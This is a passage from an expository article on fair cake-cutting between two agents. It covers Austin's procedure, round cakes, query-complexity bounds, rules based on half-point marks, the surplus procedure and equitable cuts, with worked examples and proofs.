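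Even agents who can use several pieces lose value under a perfect division, which never gives anyone more than half. A single cut inside the surplus interval gives both agents more than half.

The method extends to shares other than a half. To find a piece that both agents value at exactly 1/k, A cuts the cake into k intervals worth 1/k each to A. Unless B also values them all at 1/k, B values some interval at 1/k or less and a neighbouring one at 1/k or more. A then moves two knives from the ends of one interval to the ends of the other, keeping the piece between them worth 1/k to A, and B calls stop when it is also worth 1/k to B. The agents set this piece aside and repeat the process on the rest of the cake.

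For k = 3 on the cake of vanilla and chocolate, A's three intervals end at 1/4, 1/2 and 1. B values them at 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the knives start around the second interval and move towards the third. They stop at 1/3 and 2/3, and both agents value the piece between them at exactly one third. Several envy-free procedures for three or more people use Austin's method or this extension as a component.

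### Round cakes

Joining the two ends of the cake makes a round cake, which the literature calls a pie. Each cut runs from the centre to the edge, so dividing a pie into two connected pieces takes two cuts. Barbanel, Brams and Stromquist (2009), in *Cutting a Pie Is Not a Piece of Cake*, suggest uses such as dividing an island's shoreline or assigning on-call periods in a daily cycle. Jones (2007), in *Some Recent Results on Pie Cutting*, asks whether a cake isn't just a pie that someone has already cut once.

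Austin's procedure gives connected shares on a round cake, because the two outer pieces meet where the ends join and form a single piece. Two agents can therefore always divide a round cake into two connected shares that each agent values at exactly half.

Both agents can often get more than half of the cake by their own valuations. In the six-slice example, A values each slice at 2, while B values the two middle slices at 4 each and the others at 1 each. If B gets the two middle slices and A gets the other four, each receives 8 out of 12. One cut cannot produce this division because A's slices lie on both sides of B's. On the round version of the cake, A's four slices are connected.

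Barbanel and colleagues describe a rotating version of cut-and-choose for round cakes. A holds two knives that divide the cake into two pieces, each worth half to A. A then turns the knives all the way round, adjusting them so that each piece stays worth half to A. B watches the whole turn, picks the position at which one piece is worth the most to B, and takes that piece. On the round six-slice cake, A's halves are always three slices long. B's best choice contains slices 3 and 4 plus one more slice's length, so B gets 9 out of 12 and A gets 6.

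This division is envy-free. If both agents are hungry, it is also Pareto-optimal, which means that no other division into two connected pieces is better for one agent and at least as good for the other. If there were such a division, we could move a cut, if necessary, to give A exactly half and B more than before. This is impossible because every piece that leaves A with exactly half came up during the turn, and B chose the best of them.

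If A is not hungry, one position of the first knife may leave several positions for the second. A must then move the second knife straight to the far end of the worthless stretch and let B choose between the positions at its two ends. If A tries to gain by rotating a split into one third and two thirds, B may take the larger piece and leave A with a third.

The rotating procedure usually favours B. A division is equitable if both agents get the same relative value, each by their own measure. Barbanel and colleagues prove that two hungry agents can always divide a round cake in a way that is envy-free, equitable and Pareto-optimal. Their proof treats every division as a point in a square, with A's value on one axis and B's on the other. The set of these points has no gaps that would let a path through it avoid the diagonal, where the values are equal. The highest of these points on the diagonal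 has all three properties. In the six-slice example, the division at that point gives both agents two thirds.

The result depends on the agents being hungry. Suppose B values the whole round cake evenly, but A values only two opposite quarters. The best equitable division gives each agent half. But A could take one of the favoured quarters, which is still worth half to A, and leave B with three quarters, so no division of this cake is both equitable and Pareto-optimal.

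A restriction on the cuts can have the same effect. If the agents may only cut along a diameter, B, whose measure is flat, always gets exactly half. If A values the first half of the circle at 3/4 and the second at 1/4, A gets between 1/4 and 3/4, depending on the diameter. The only Pareto-optimal division gives A 3/4 and B 1/2, while the only equitable one gives both 1/2.

Barbanel and colleagues did not know of a moving-knife procedure that achieves all three properties. A year later Barbanel and Brams proposed two. In one, the gap procedure, the referee moves a knife around the cake. Each agent, out of the other's sight, moves k − 1 knives that, together with the referee's knife, keep the cake divided into k parts the agent values equally. At each position, the referee counts s of A's parts clockwise from the referee's knife and s of B's parts counterclockwise. If the two stretches do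 not overlap, some division gives both agents at least s/k. The referee finds the largest s for which the stretches do not overlap at some position on the circle, and cuts there.

With k = 100 on the round six-slice cake, s would be 66. Each agent would value its piece at between 0.66 and 0.67, close to the best equal share of two thirds. In general, the division is envy-free, and the agents' values differ by at most 1/k.

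The second answer is exact, but it requires the agents to report their whole value measures to a referee, who calculates which two cuts give both the highest equal value. Barbanel and Brams leave open whether a procedure is still of the same kind when the referee calculates rather than just moving a knife.

Round cakes also allow exact division into unequal shares. Jones reports a theorem by Brams, Jones and Klamler that, for any fraction p, two cuts can divide the cake into a piece that A values at p and a remainder that B values at 1 − p. This could help two people who paid different amounts for the cake.

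The proof goes round the circle from a fixed point. Let f(t) be B's value for the stretch from that point that A values at t, minus t. This function returns to zero after a full turn and then repeats, so the difference f(t + p) − f(t) averages zero over a full turn and must be zero for some t. The piece between the points where A's value reaches t and t + p is then worth p to both agents. On a line, this piece may run off the end of the cake, so a single interval worth p to both agents need not exist for every p.

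### Replacing the knives with questions

Brânzei and Nisan gave the first formal definition that covers the known moving-knife procedures. They define a moving-knife step as a fixed number of devices whose values change continuously over time. Each device is either a knife, whose value is a position on the cake, or a trigger, whose value is a number that reaches zero when the knives should stop. The first device is a knife whose position equals the time. The referee must be able to work out each later device's value from the time and the earlier devices' values, using a limited number of cut and evaluation queries to one agent. A complete procedure is a finite series of such steps and ordinary queries.

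The second stage of Austin's procedure needs three devices: a left knife, a right knife and a trigger. A cut query to A places the right knife so that the piece between the knives is worth 1/2 to A. The trigger equals B's value for that piece minus 1/2. It has opposite signs at the start and the end, or is zero at both, so it must be zero at some point.

A referee can search for this point by repeated halving. Each round takes two cut queries to A, one for each knife, and two evaluation queries to B, which give the value of the piece between them. If B values the piece at less than half, the referee tries a position further right. If B values it at more than half, the referee goes back to the left. On the cake of vanilla and chocolate, the search begins like this:

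| Round | Left knife | Right knife | B's value between the knives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1875 | 0.6250 | 0.4375 |
| 2 | 0.2813 | 0.8125 | 0.5313 |
| 3 | 0.2344 | 0.7188 | 0.4844 |
| 4 | 0.2578 | 0.7656 | 0.5078 |

The error halves in every round, and after seven rounds it is below a thousandth. On other cakes, the search may reach an interval that is tiny to A but still valuable to B. The referee then keeps halving the interval according to B's values. Brânzei and Nisan prove that the number of queries grows in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error, so each extra decimal place takes about the same number of additional queries.

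No series of questions can improve on this rate when the division uses only two cuts. To prove it, Brânzei and Nisan imagine an opponent who makes up the agents' answers as the questions arrive. The opponent keeps track of two short intervals that contain the correct cuts but none of the cuts made so far. The opponent can answer each question so that the correct cuts still lie in intervals a hundredth as long, so no fixed number of questions is enough for every degree of precision. The same rate applies to the search for a single cut that gives two agents equal relative values.

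Their general theorem covers any procedure that fits the definition and has a fixed number of steps, as long as the agents' densities stay between two positive constants. The lower limit matters because the referee narrows the search by an agent's value, and an interval worth very little to the agent may still be long if their density there is close to zero. Brânzei and Nisan show that the lower limit is unnecessary if the rules allow evaluation queries at any point, since the referee can then halve the interval's length directly.

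The definition also requires that small errors make the division only slightly worse. Without this condition, someone could add a rule to Austin's procedure that gives A the whole cake unless B values the middle piece at exactly half. With perfect knives, the rule would never apply. But a referee who found the position by halving would almost always be slightly off, so B would get nothing.

Evaluation queries alone are less reliable than the search for half-points suggested earlier. If the agents' densities have no upper limit, nearly all the value could lie in a stretch too short for the referee to find with these queries, and the referee might not find any fair division. If the densities have an upper limit, the referee can replace each cut query with a number of evaluation queries that again grows in proportion to log(1/ε).

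## Rules that use two marks

Cut-and-choose and the moving knife both cut at one agent's half-point. A referee can make the same cuts, or any cut between the two half-points, by asking both agents to report their half-points at the same time. Each agent's reported half-point is their mark. The referee cuts between the marks or at one of them, at a point that depends only on the two marks, and each agent gets the side that contains their own mark. If the cut is at one agent's mark, that agent gets the side away from the other mark.

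Nobody has to play the cutter or the chooser, and since the agents report together, neither can adjust their mark to the other's.

### The rightmost-mark rule

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai propose a rule with three steps:

1. Each agent marks a point that divides the cake into two pieces they value equally. An agent with several half-points marks the one furthest to the right.
2. The referee cuts at the mark further to the right, and the owner of that mark gets the piece to the right of the cut.
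3. The other agent gets the piece to the left.

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai call the fairness of this rule obvious. To prove it, suppose B's mark is the rightmost one, at r, and A's is at l ≤ r. B gets [r, c], which is worth exactly half the cake to B. A gets [0, r], which contains [0, l], a piece worth half the cake to A, so A gets at least half. The division is therefore proportional, and because the two pieces make up the whole cake, it is also envy-free.

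On the cake of vanilla and chocolate, A marks 3/8 and B marks 1/2. The rule cuts at the right-hand mark, 1/2, so A gets all the vanilla, worth 2/3 to A, and B gets the chocolate, worth 1/2 to B. Cut-and-choose gives the same division when B cuts. For hungry agents, the rule always gives the same division as cut-and-choose when the agent whose half-point is further right cuts, so which agent has the cutter's disadvantage depends on their tastes. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai choose the right-hand mark so that neither agent loses when the cake grows at its right-hand end. For hungry agents, no other proportional one-cut rule has this property.

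The instruction to mark the rightmost half-point matters when an agent is not hungry. On the six-slice cake whose two middle slices are worthless to B, A marks 2.375 and B can mark any point from 2 to 4. B gets exactly half in every case, but A's share varies:

| B's mark | Cut | A's side | A's relative value | B's relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.375 | right | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | left | 0.69 | 0.50 |
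| 4 | 4 | left | 1.00 | 0.50 |

An agent who follows the instruction marks 4, which gives A everything A values. In effect, the owner of the rightmost mark takes the shortest right-hand piece worth half to them. A referee who collects the marks through cut queries has to check which point a query returns when several qualify. *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (Ortega and Segal-Halevi, 2019) lets a cut query return the smallest suitable point, which here is 2 and leads to the wasteful cut at 2.375.

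### The leftmost mark and the moving knife

The mirror image of this rule cuts at the leftmost mark and gives its owner the piece to the left. Ortega and Segal-Halevi call it "leftmost leaves", because with more than two agents the owner of the leftmost mark leaves with a piece and the others repeat the step on the rest. When agents answer honestly, it gives the same division as Dubins and Spanier's moving knife, which cuts the vanilla and chocolate cake at 3/8. The right convention for "leftmost leaves" is to mark the smallest suitable point, because this gives the owner of the leftmost mark the shortest left-hand piece worth half to them.

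A knife that starts at the right-hand end stops at the rightmost mark instead. Manabe and Okamoto (2012) describe this version in *A Cryptographic Moving-Knife Cake-Cutting Protocol*.

They wanted a version that works over the internet, where delays in transmission prevent everyone from watching a knife at the same moment. Marks solve that problem but create another, since a referee who collects them learns both half-points and could pass one agent's mark to the other. They replace the referee with a method from secure auctions:

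- Each agent rounds their mark to a whole number on a fine scale, encrypts it and publishes the result.
- The agents hold separate parts of the decryption key, so nobody can read a mark alone.
- Together they compute the largest mark and its owner without decrypting the other marks, and each agent proves that they followed the steps.

The agents learn only the largest mark and whose it is, so they give away no more than they would with a moving knife.

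### Cutting halfway between the marks

A third rule cuts at the midpoint of the two marks. Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2018), in *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, call it symmetric cut-and-choose, and Ortega and Segal-Halevi call it cut-middle. On the vanilla and chocolate cake, the cut falls at 7/16, and A gets 7/12 and B gets 9/16.

If both agents mark their half-points honestly, the midpoint between the marks is a fair cut. An agent who marks honestly gets at least half whatever the other agent reports, because their piece always extends at least to their own mark. If both agents are hungry and their half-points differ, both get more than half.

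Envy-freeness here doesn't require additive values, only that an agent never prefers a piece to a larger one that contains it. Suppose A is indifferent between [0, l] and [l, c], and the cut falls at x ≥ l with A on the left. A likes [0, x] at least as much as [0, l], and likes [l, c] at least as much as [x, c], so A does not envy B. The argument fails for an agent who sometimes prefers less cake to more. Such an agent is better off as the chooser in cut-and-choose, because the chooser compares the actual pieces.

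On the vanilla and chocolate cake, cutting at the midpoint gives each agent the same value as they would get on average by tossing a coin for the roles, because each agent's density is constant between the marks. On other cakes, the part from l to the midpoint may hold nearly all of an agent's value for the surplus interval, or almost none of it.

The midpoint also depends on how the referee measures the cake. Suppose two farmers value a field along its length just as the two agents value the vanilla and chocolate cake, but the field is a wedge whose width grows in proportion to the distance from its left-hand tip. The point halfway between their marks is 0.4375 by distance but about 0.442 by area, because the area to the left of a point grows with the square of its distance from the tip. The farmers' preferences give no reason to favour either measure. The leftmost and rightmost rules avoid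 this choice because they use only the order of the marks.

Encryption cannot keep the marks private under the midpoint rule. A knows its own mark, 3/8, and sees the cut at 7/16, so A can work out that B's mark is 2 × 7/16 − 3/8 = 1/2.

### Swapping the agents' names

Manabe and Okamoto argue that older fairness properties, including equitability, do not directly address envy of another agent's role. They also consider equitability very difficult to achieve. They therefore look for procedures in which no agent envies another's role or piece, and they give one for two agents and one for three.

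A rule is symmetric in Chèze's sense if swapping the agents' names doesn't change the value either of them gets. Bei, Huzhang and Suksompong (2018) call the same requirement anonymity in *Truthful Fair Division without Free Disposal*.

The leftmost, midpoint and rightmost rules all give the same division whatever order the agents are listed in. The cut depends only on where the marks are, and each agent's side depends only on whose mark is further left.

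The only case that needs care is a tie, when both marks fall at the same point. Ortega and Segal-Halevi then give the left piece to the agent listed first, so swapping the names swaps the pieces. Both agents value each piece at exactly half, so neither agent's value changes. The rule would fail a stricter test that requires each agent to get the same piece, not just the same value. Ties can do more harm when there are more agents. Chèze points out that the Even–Paz method, which splits a larger group around its middle mark and repeats the step in each half, is not symmetric if the referee breaks ties by list order.

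Chèze also shows how to turn any deterministic envy-free procedure into a symmetric one. The referee runs the procedure once for every possible order of the agents and keeps the divisions with the fewest pieces. Among these, the referee picks the one whose first cut is furthest left, comparing later cuts to break ties.

With two agents, the referee runs cut-and-choose twice, with each agent cutting once. On the cake of vanilla and chocolate, the cut falls at 3/8 when A cuts and at 1/2 when B does, and the referee keeps 3/8. It doesn't matter which agent the list names first, since the referee runs both orders. If both runs cut at the same point but assign the sides differently, the referee can keep either division, because both are envy-free and so each agent must value the two sides equally.

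For hungry agents, the construction therefore gives the leftmost-mark rule. Chèze justifies preferring the left by imagining a mediator who serves the cake from that end, so that an agent who readily accepts the first piece gets it quickly. By the same argument, a referee who kept the rightmost cut would get the rightmost-mark rule. The two runs take four queries, but asking for the marks directly takes two.

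### Reversing the cake

A rule can pass the test of swapped names and still favour one agent because of where their half-point lies. Turning the cake around, so that the chocolate is on the left and the vanilla on the right, changes nothing the agents care about, but it moves A's half-point to 5/8 and leaves B's at 1/2.

| Rule | Original cake: cut | A | B | Reversed cake: cut | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
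| Leftmost mark | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Midpoint | 0.438 | 0.583 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.583 | 0.563 |
| Rightmost mark | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.625 |

Reversing the cake gives the whole surplus to the other agent under the leftmost and rightmost rules, but doesn't change the cut under the midpoint rule. All three rules cut at l + t(r − l), where l and r are the left and right marks and t is 0, 1/2 or 1. On the reversed cake, the same formula cuts at the point that was r − t(r − l) on the original. The two points are the same for all marks only if t = 1/2.

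Some rules outside this formula also make the same cut when the cake is reversed. For instance, the referee could cut at the centre of the cake if it lies between the marks, and otherwise at the mark nearer to the centre. On the cake of vanilla and chocolate, this rule cuts at 1/2 and gives A the whole surplus, so a rule that is unaffected by reversal need not split the surplus between the agents.

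How much the test matters depends on the good. A surveyor can measure a strip of land from either end, and it would be odd if the division depended on which one. The test matters less for the hours of a day or for a cake that can grow at only one end, because these have a natural direction.

Bei and colleagues define a much stronger requirement, position obliviousness, for agents who want some parts of the cake equally and the rest not at all. What each agent gets may depend only on how much of the cake each wants alone and how much both want, not on where those parts lie. No fair one-cut rule meets this requirement. Suppose B wants the whole cake and A wants only half of it. If A's half is in the middle, both half-points are at 1/2, and a fair cut gives each agent exactly half. If A's half is on the left, A's half-point is at 1/4 and B's is still at 1/2. Every fair cut then gives at least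 one agent more than half, although the amounts they want are the same.

### The limit of two marks

For hungry agents, the two marks determine which cuts are fair and whether both agents can get more than half, but not how much either agent values the surplus interval.

B, who values the whole cake evenly, now faces one of two other agents, C or D, instead of A. C and D both have density 4/3 on [0, 3/8], so their half-points are at 3/8, like A's. From 3/8 to 1/2, C has density 3 and D has density 1/3. On the rest of the cake, C has density 1/4 and D has density 11/12, which brings each total to 1. The marks are 3/8 and 1/2 whether B faces A, C or D.

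For each pair, we can find the cut that gives both agents the same relative value. Against C, the condition is 3(x − 3/8) = 1/2 − x, so x = 13/32. Against D, it is (x − 3/8)/3 = 1/2 − x, so x = 15/32.

| B's opponent | Opponent's value for the surplus interval | Equal-value cut | Value to each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3/8 | 13/32 | 19/32 |
| D | 1/24 | 15/32 | 17/32 |

A rule that depends only on the marks must cut at the same point for both pairs, so it can equalise the two agents' values in at most one pair. Cutting at the midpoint, 14/32, equalises them in neither, since B gets 0.56 in both pairs while C gets about 0.69 and D about 0.52.

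The marks do not restrict where the equal-value cut lies inside the surplus interval. Any point x strictly between the marks is the equal-value cut for some pair of hungry agents with those marks, since it is enough that the left-hand agent values [l, x] exactly as much as the right-hand agent values [x, r]. The marks also do not limit how unequal the result can be. At any cut strictly inside the interval, the left-hand agent may value [l, x] at nearly half the cake while the right-hand agent values [x, r] at almost nothing. The left-hand agent then gets nearly the whole cake by their own measure, and the right-hand agent gets barely more than half. Cut-and-choose allows a gap of the same size.

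The referee could get closer to equal values by asking more questions. One way is to cut provisionally at the midpoint and ask both agents what their part of the surplus interval is worth to them. C would answer 3/16 and B 1/16, so the cut should move left. D would answer 1/48 and B 1/16, so it should move right. Repeating this step brings the values as close to equal as desired. But Segal-Halevi and Sziklai cite a proof by Cechlárová and Pillárová that no finite series of questions always finds a connected, proportional division with exactly equal values. To compute the exact cut, the referee needs the agents' value measures across the surplus interval.

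## Sharing the surplus by value

To divide the surplus by value, the referee needs more than two marks, either the agents' value measures or their answers to a longer series of questions. The referee can then choose a cut that gives both agents the same fraction of the surplus, each by their own measure, or one that gives them whole pieces of equal relative value. The two cuts are usually different.

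### The surplus procedure

In 2006 Brams and colleagues published the surplus procedure, which gives both agents the same fraction of the surplus. From here on the cake has length 1, so that c can stand for the cut. The procedure has five steps:

1. Each agent reports a value measure for the whole cake to a referee, independently of the other.
2. The referee works out the half-points h_A and h_B from the reports.
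3. If the half-points coincide, the referee cuts there and decides at random who gets which side.
4. Otherwise, if h_A is the left one, A gets [0, h_A] and B gets [h_B, 1]. Each agent now has exactly half.
5. The referee cuts the surplus interval at the point c where both agents get the same fraction p of its value. A also gets [h_A, c], and B also gets [c, h_B].

With v_A and v_B for the agents' values, the condition on c is

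p = v_A([h_A, c]) / v_A([h_A, h_B]) = v_B([c, h_B]) / v_B([h_A, h_B]).

As the cut moves from h_A to h_B, A's fraction rises from 0 to 1 and B's falls from 1 to 0. The two fractions must therefore be equal at some point, and if the agents are hungry, there is exactly one such point.

On the vanilla and chocolate cake, both densities are constant between 3/8 and 1/2, so both fractions equal 1/2 at the midpoint, c = 7/16. The referee makes the same division by cutting halfway between the marks.

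The cut moves away from the midpoint if an agent's value is spread unevenly within the surplus interval. Suppose B still values the surplus at 1/8 but likes its right half three times as much as its left half. Then c = 0.45 and p = 0.6, so each agent gets 60 per cent of the surplus by their own measure. In total, A gets 0.6 of the cake's value and B gets 0.575.

The formula depends on how an agent's value is spread across the surplus interval, not on how large that value is. Opponents C and D value the surplus very differently, but each has a constant density there, so the procedure cuts at 7/16 against either of them, as the midpoint rule does.

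The procedure requires much more information than cut-and-choose. Brams and colleagues suggest that agents could sketch their value functions or pick one from several ready-made shapes. The referee could also collect the half-points first, tell each agent which side of their own half-point the other's lies on, and ask for values on that side only. This shortens the reports, but each agent learns something about the other before finishing their own report.

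### Rule 5b

The fraction p can be below one half, in which case each agent values the other's part of the surplus more than their own. This happens when A's value within the surplus interval lies mostly towards the right and B's mostly towards the left. In the 2007 version, Brams and colleagues kept the fifth step as rule 5a and added rule 5b for this case.

Under rule 5b, the agent who values the surplus more is the winner. If that is A, the referee calculates

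r = v_A([h_A, h_B]) / (v_A([h_A, h_B]) + v_B([h_A, h_B])),

which is more than 1/2. The referee then cuts where A gets the fraction r of the surplus by A's own measure, and B gets what remains.

For example, take two agents with half-points at 3/8 and 1/2 and these values for the two halves of the surplus interval, each half being uniform inside:

| Agent | [3/8, 7/16] | [7/16, 1/2] | Whole surplus |
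|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| B | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.100 |

Rule 5a cuts at 7/16, which gives each agent only a quarter of the surplus, for a total of 0.55 for A and 0.525 for B. If the agents swapped their parts of the surplus, A would have 0.65 and B 0.575, but each would hold two separate intervals. Rule 5b makes A the winner with r = 2/3, which moves the cut to 17/36 (about 0.472) and gives A 0.633 and B 0.511.

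Brams and colleagues justify the rule by saying that the agent who places more value on the surplus deserves more of it. Since r is above 1/2 and p is below it, the winner always gets a larger fraction of the surplus than under rule 5a, and the loser gets a smaller one.

The rule can also make the result change abruptly. When B faces C, p is exactly 1/2, so rule 5a applies and C gets 0.69. A tiny change in the reports could push p just below 1/2, and rule 5b would then give C three quarters of the surplus, raising C's total to about 0.78 and lowering B's from 0.56 to 0.53. If both agents value the surplus equally, the rule does not determine a winner, and the referee needs some other way to choose one.

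### Agents with several half-points

Hill (2008) objects in *Counterexamples in Cake-Cutting* that the surplus procedure is not well defined, because an agent may have more than one half-point. In Hill's example, one agent values the cake evenly, while the other values only the first and last quarters, with density 2 on each. Every point from 1/4 to 3/4 is a half-point for the second agent.

A convention for choosing one of these points does not help much. If the referee picks 1/4, the surplus interval is [1/4, 1/2], which the second agent considers worthless, so the formula for that agent's fraction gives 0/0. The same happens with every other choice except 1/2. If the referee picks 1/2, the half-points coincide and each agent gets exactly half, even though a cut at 1/4 would give the first agent three quarters and still leave the second with half.

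The objection disappears if both agents are hungry. Each then has a single half-point, and any surplus interval has positive value for both. Hill mentions this repair but finds the assumption unnatural, since it requires every agent to like chocolate and every other part of the cake. In Hill's view, a procedure is hardly an improvement if it needs conditions that cut-and-choose and the moving knife do not.

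A weaker assumption is enough, namely that the agents agree about which stretches are worthless. The referee can then treat those stretches as if they had no length, and both agents are hungry for the rest. Brams and colleagues state that no part of the cake has value for one agent and none for the other. They present this as a consequence of absolute continuity, a technical condition that only ensures that pieces of zero length are worthless. But Hill's example satisfies that condition, and its middle half is worthless to only one agent, so the statement has to be a separate assumption. It still excludes many ordinary disagreements, such as one between a person who likes candied fruit and a person who finds it worthless.

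### The equitable cut

Let F_A(x) and F_B(x) be the agents' relative values for the piece [0, x]. With A on the left, the equitable cut e, which gives both agents the same relative value, satisfies F_A(e) = 1 − F_B(e), or

F_A(e) + F_B(e) = 1.

There is always a point where F_A + F_B equals 1, because the sum goes from 0 at the left end of the cake to 2 at the right end without jumps.

The value that the agents get is unique. Neither F_A nor F_B ever decreases, so if their sum equals 1 at two different points, both functions must be constant between those points. Both agents therefore consider that stretch worthless, and each gets the same value whichever point the referee uses. Hungry agents consider no stretch worthless, so for them the cut is unique too.

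Dividing the equation by two shows that e is the half-point of an imaginary agent whose value for every piece is the average of A's and B's relative values. On the cake of vanilla and chocolate, this agent's density on the vanilla is (4/3 + 1)/2 = 7/6. The half-point is where 7x/6 = 1/2, so e = 3/7. A's piece is worth 4/3 × 3/7 = 4/7 to A, and B's piece is worth 1 − 3/7 = 4/7 to B.

Brânzei and Nisan point out that the equitable cut stays the same if the agents exchange sides. Both then get 3/7 instead of 4/7. In general, if one order gives both agents w, the other gives both 1 − w, so at least one order is proportional. The equitable cut of two hungry agents therefore lies between their half-points, by the lemma on fair cuts, and the order with A on the left is proportional if h_A is to the left of h_B.

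Michael Jones studied this cut for two people in 2002. Citing his work, Brams and colleagues write that e is unique if the agents' measures are absolutely continuous. The value each agent receives is then unique, but e itself may not be. For example, if both agents care only about the first and last quarters of the cake and value them equally, every cut from 1/4 to 3/4 is equitable.

In *On the existence of equitable cake divisions* (2013), Cechlárová, Doboš and Pillárová proved that, for more than two agents, an equitable division into single intervals exists for any order of the agents, and that at least one order also makes it proportional. An equitable division exists even in the example Hill had offered as a counterexample, where the left-hand agent values the cake evenly, the middle agent values only the last third, and the right-hand agent values only the first third. Cuts at 0 and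 1/2 are equitable there because all three agents get nothing, so a referee has to compare orders to find a better division.

### Equal fractions or equal values

The choice between c and e depends on whether the agents should get the same fraction of the surplus, as c gives them, or the same fraction of the whole cake, as e does. Neither cut requires the referee to compare one agent's pleasure with the other's.

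In favour of c, Brams and colleagues argue that an agent who values the surplus more should get more value from it. In favour of e, they give the egalitarian view that both agents, who already have half each, should gain equally from the rest. They don't settle this dispute, but they prefer c because, they claim, it rewards honest reports.

The two principles can divide the surplus very differently. Suppose both densities are constant across the surplus interval, with the surplus worth s_A to A and s_B to B. Then c gives each agent half of the surplus, but e gives A the fraction s_B/(s_A + s_B), so the agent who values the surplus less gets more of it. C values the surplus three times as highly as B does, and gets only a quarter of it under e. Someone who wants the cake to go where people value it most would consider this backwards, but for an egalitarian it is the purpose of the rule, because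 a small slice of the surplus benefits C as much as a large one benefits B. Rule 5b's fraction r = s_A/(s_A + s_B) is the reverse of the equitable one.

The cut e also depends on valuing the whole cake at 1 for each agent. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai study a version that equalises absolute values instead, and it is not proportional. If the cake of vanilla and chocolate is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, this version cuts at 8/11. Each agent gets an absolute value of 9/11, which is only 27 per cent of the cake's value to B. Multiplying all of an agent's values by a constant does not change c, because the constant cancels in the fraction.

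Some evidence suggests that people care about equal values. *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2019) describes an experiment in which people had a limited time to agree on how to assign a set of objects. They chose equitable and Pareto-optimal outcomes far more often than envy-free ones. But when objects can't be split, there may be no attractive envy-free option. With a cake, every cut in the surplus interval is envy-free, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how people would choose between c and e.

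### Why no finite series of questions is enough

To find e, the referee has to find where two curves cross. One is A's value for the left piece, which rises as the cut moves right, and the other is B's value for the right piece, which falls. Each answer to a query fixes one point on one curve. The crossing could still be at any of many places between the points fixed so far.

The first proof that this is a real obstacle, by Cechlárová and Pillárová (2011), in *On the computability of equitable divisions*, covers three or more agents who each get one interval. Procaccia and Wang (2017), in *A Lower Bound for Equitable Cake Cutting*, extended the impossibility to any number of agents, even if they may receive several pieces. For two agents and one cut, Brânzei and Nisan use the same kind of opponent as in their proof about Austin's procedure, one who invents the agents' answers. The opponent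 starts with these values:

| Agent | [0, 0.4] | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.6, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.55 |

If A takes the left piece, a cut at 0.4 gives A 0.55 and B 0.56, and a cut at 0.6 gives A 0.56 and B 0.55. Moving the cut left from 0.4 or right from 0.6 widens the gap. The equitable cut therefore lies strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, and any cut outside that interval leaves the two values at least 0.01 apart.

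Suppose the referee asks A for the point with value 0.553 to its left. The opponent answers with a point inside the interval, say 0.45, and then picks two new points to its right. The piece to the left of the first new point is worth 0.5551 to A and 0.4448 to B. The piece to the left of the second is worth 0.5552 to A and 0.4449 to B. The pattern is the same as before, with a gap of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, and the referee has not asked about any point between the new ones.

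The opponent can do this after every question, so after k questions the gap is still at least 0.01/100^k and never reaches zero. A referee who guesses a cut inside the remaining interval does no better, because the opponent can still choose measures that make the guess wrong.

The cut c is just as hard to find as the equitable cut e, because c is the equitable cut of the surplus interval treated as a cake of its own. Any small cake can be made the surplus interval of a larger one by placing it between two extra slices. Let A value the left slice at 1/2 and the small cake and the right slice at 1/4 each, and let B value the right slice at 1/2 and the small cake and the left slice at 1/4 each. A finite method that always found c on the large cake would then also find e on the small one. A referee who uses the surplus procedure therefore needs the agents' reported value functions.

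Even with complete value functions, the equitable cut may have no known formula. Hill gives the example of one agent with a flat density and another whose density follows the bell curve between 0 and 1. Computed numerically, the cut is at about 0.470 and gives each agent about 0.53. Hill warns that fairness may be lost without an exact solution, but for two agents this danger is small. Any cut between the half-points, 0.44 and 0.5, is still proportional, and a small error only makes the values slightly unequal.

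### Finding the equitable cut up to a small error

Cechlárová and Pillárová also describe a finite method that makes the agents' values differ by at most a chosen ε. It finds the common value one binary digit at a time. For two agents, the referee first uses the marks to decide which agent gets the left piece. In each round, the referee proposes a value, asks the left-hand agent for the smallest piece worth that much, and asks the right-hand agent whether the rest is worth at least as much to them. If it is, the referee raises the proposal, and otherwise lowers it, halving the step each time.

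On the cake of vanilla and chocolate, the search goes as follows:

| Round | Proposed value | A's cut | B's value for the rest | Enough for B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.3750 | 0.6250 | yes |
| 2 | 0.7500 | 0.6250 | 0.3750 | no |
| 3 | 0.6250 | 0.4688 | 0.5313 | no |
| 4 | 0.5625 | 0.4219 | 0.5781 | yes |
| 5 | 0.5938 | 0.4453 | 0.5547 | no |
| 6 | 0.5781 | 0.4336 | 0.5664 | no |
| 7 | 0.5703 | 0.4277 | 0.5723 | yes |

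After seven rounds, the referee knows that the common value is between 0.5703 and 0.5781. The true value, 4/7, is about 0.5714.

The referee can't always cut at the last successful point of A, the left-hand agent, because B may place a lot of value just to the right of it, where A sees almost none. So the referee also asks B for the shortest right-hand piece that B values at the upper limit, here 0.5781. The referee then cuts where that piece starts or at A's point, whichever is further right. In this example B's piece would start at 0.4219, so the cut stays at 0.4277. A gets 0.5703 and B gets 0.5723.

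Ten rounds are enough to bring the error below a thousandth, for a total of 23 queries: two for the marks, two in each round and the extra one at the end. Each further decimal place takes three or four more rounds, the same logarithmic rate as in the search for Austin's two cuts.

### Two moving knives

With knives, the agents can find e exactly. Brânzei and Nisan give a procedure for hungry agents. A slides a knife from the left end and keeps announcing the value of the piece to its left. B moves a second knife ahead of A's, so that the piece between the knives is always worth as much to B as the left piece is to A. When B's knife reaches the right end, B calls "stop" and the referee cuts at A's knife.

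On the vanilla and chocolate cake, a left piece of length x is worth 4x/3 to A, so B holds the second knife at x + 4x/3 = 7x/3. That knife reaches the end of the cake when x = 3/7. If the agents have taken the wrong sides, the procedure leaves both with less than half, and they can swap pieces.

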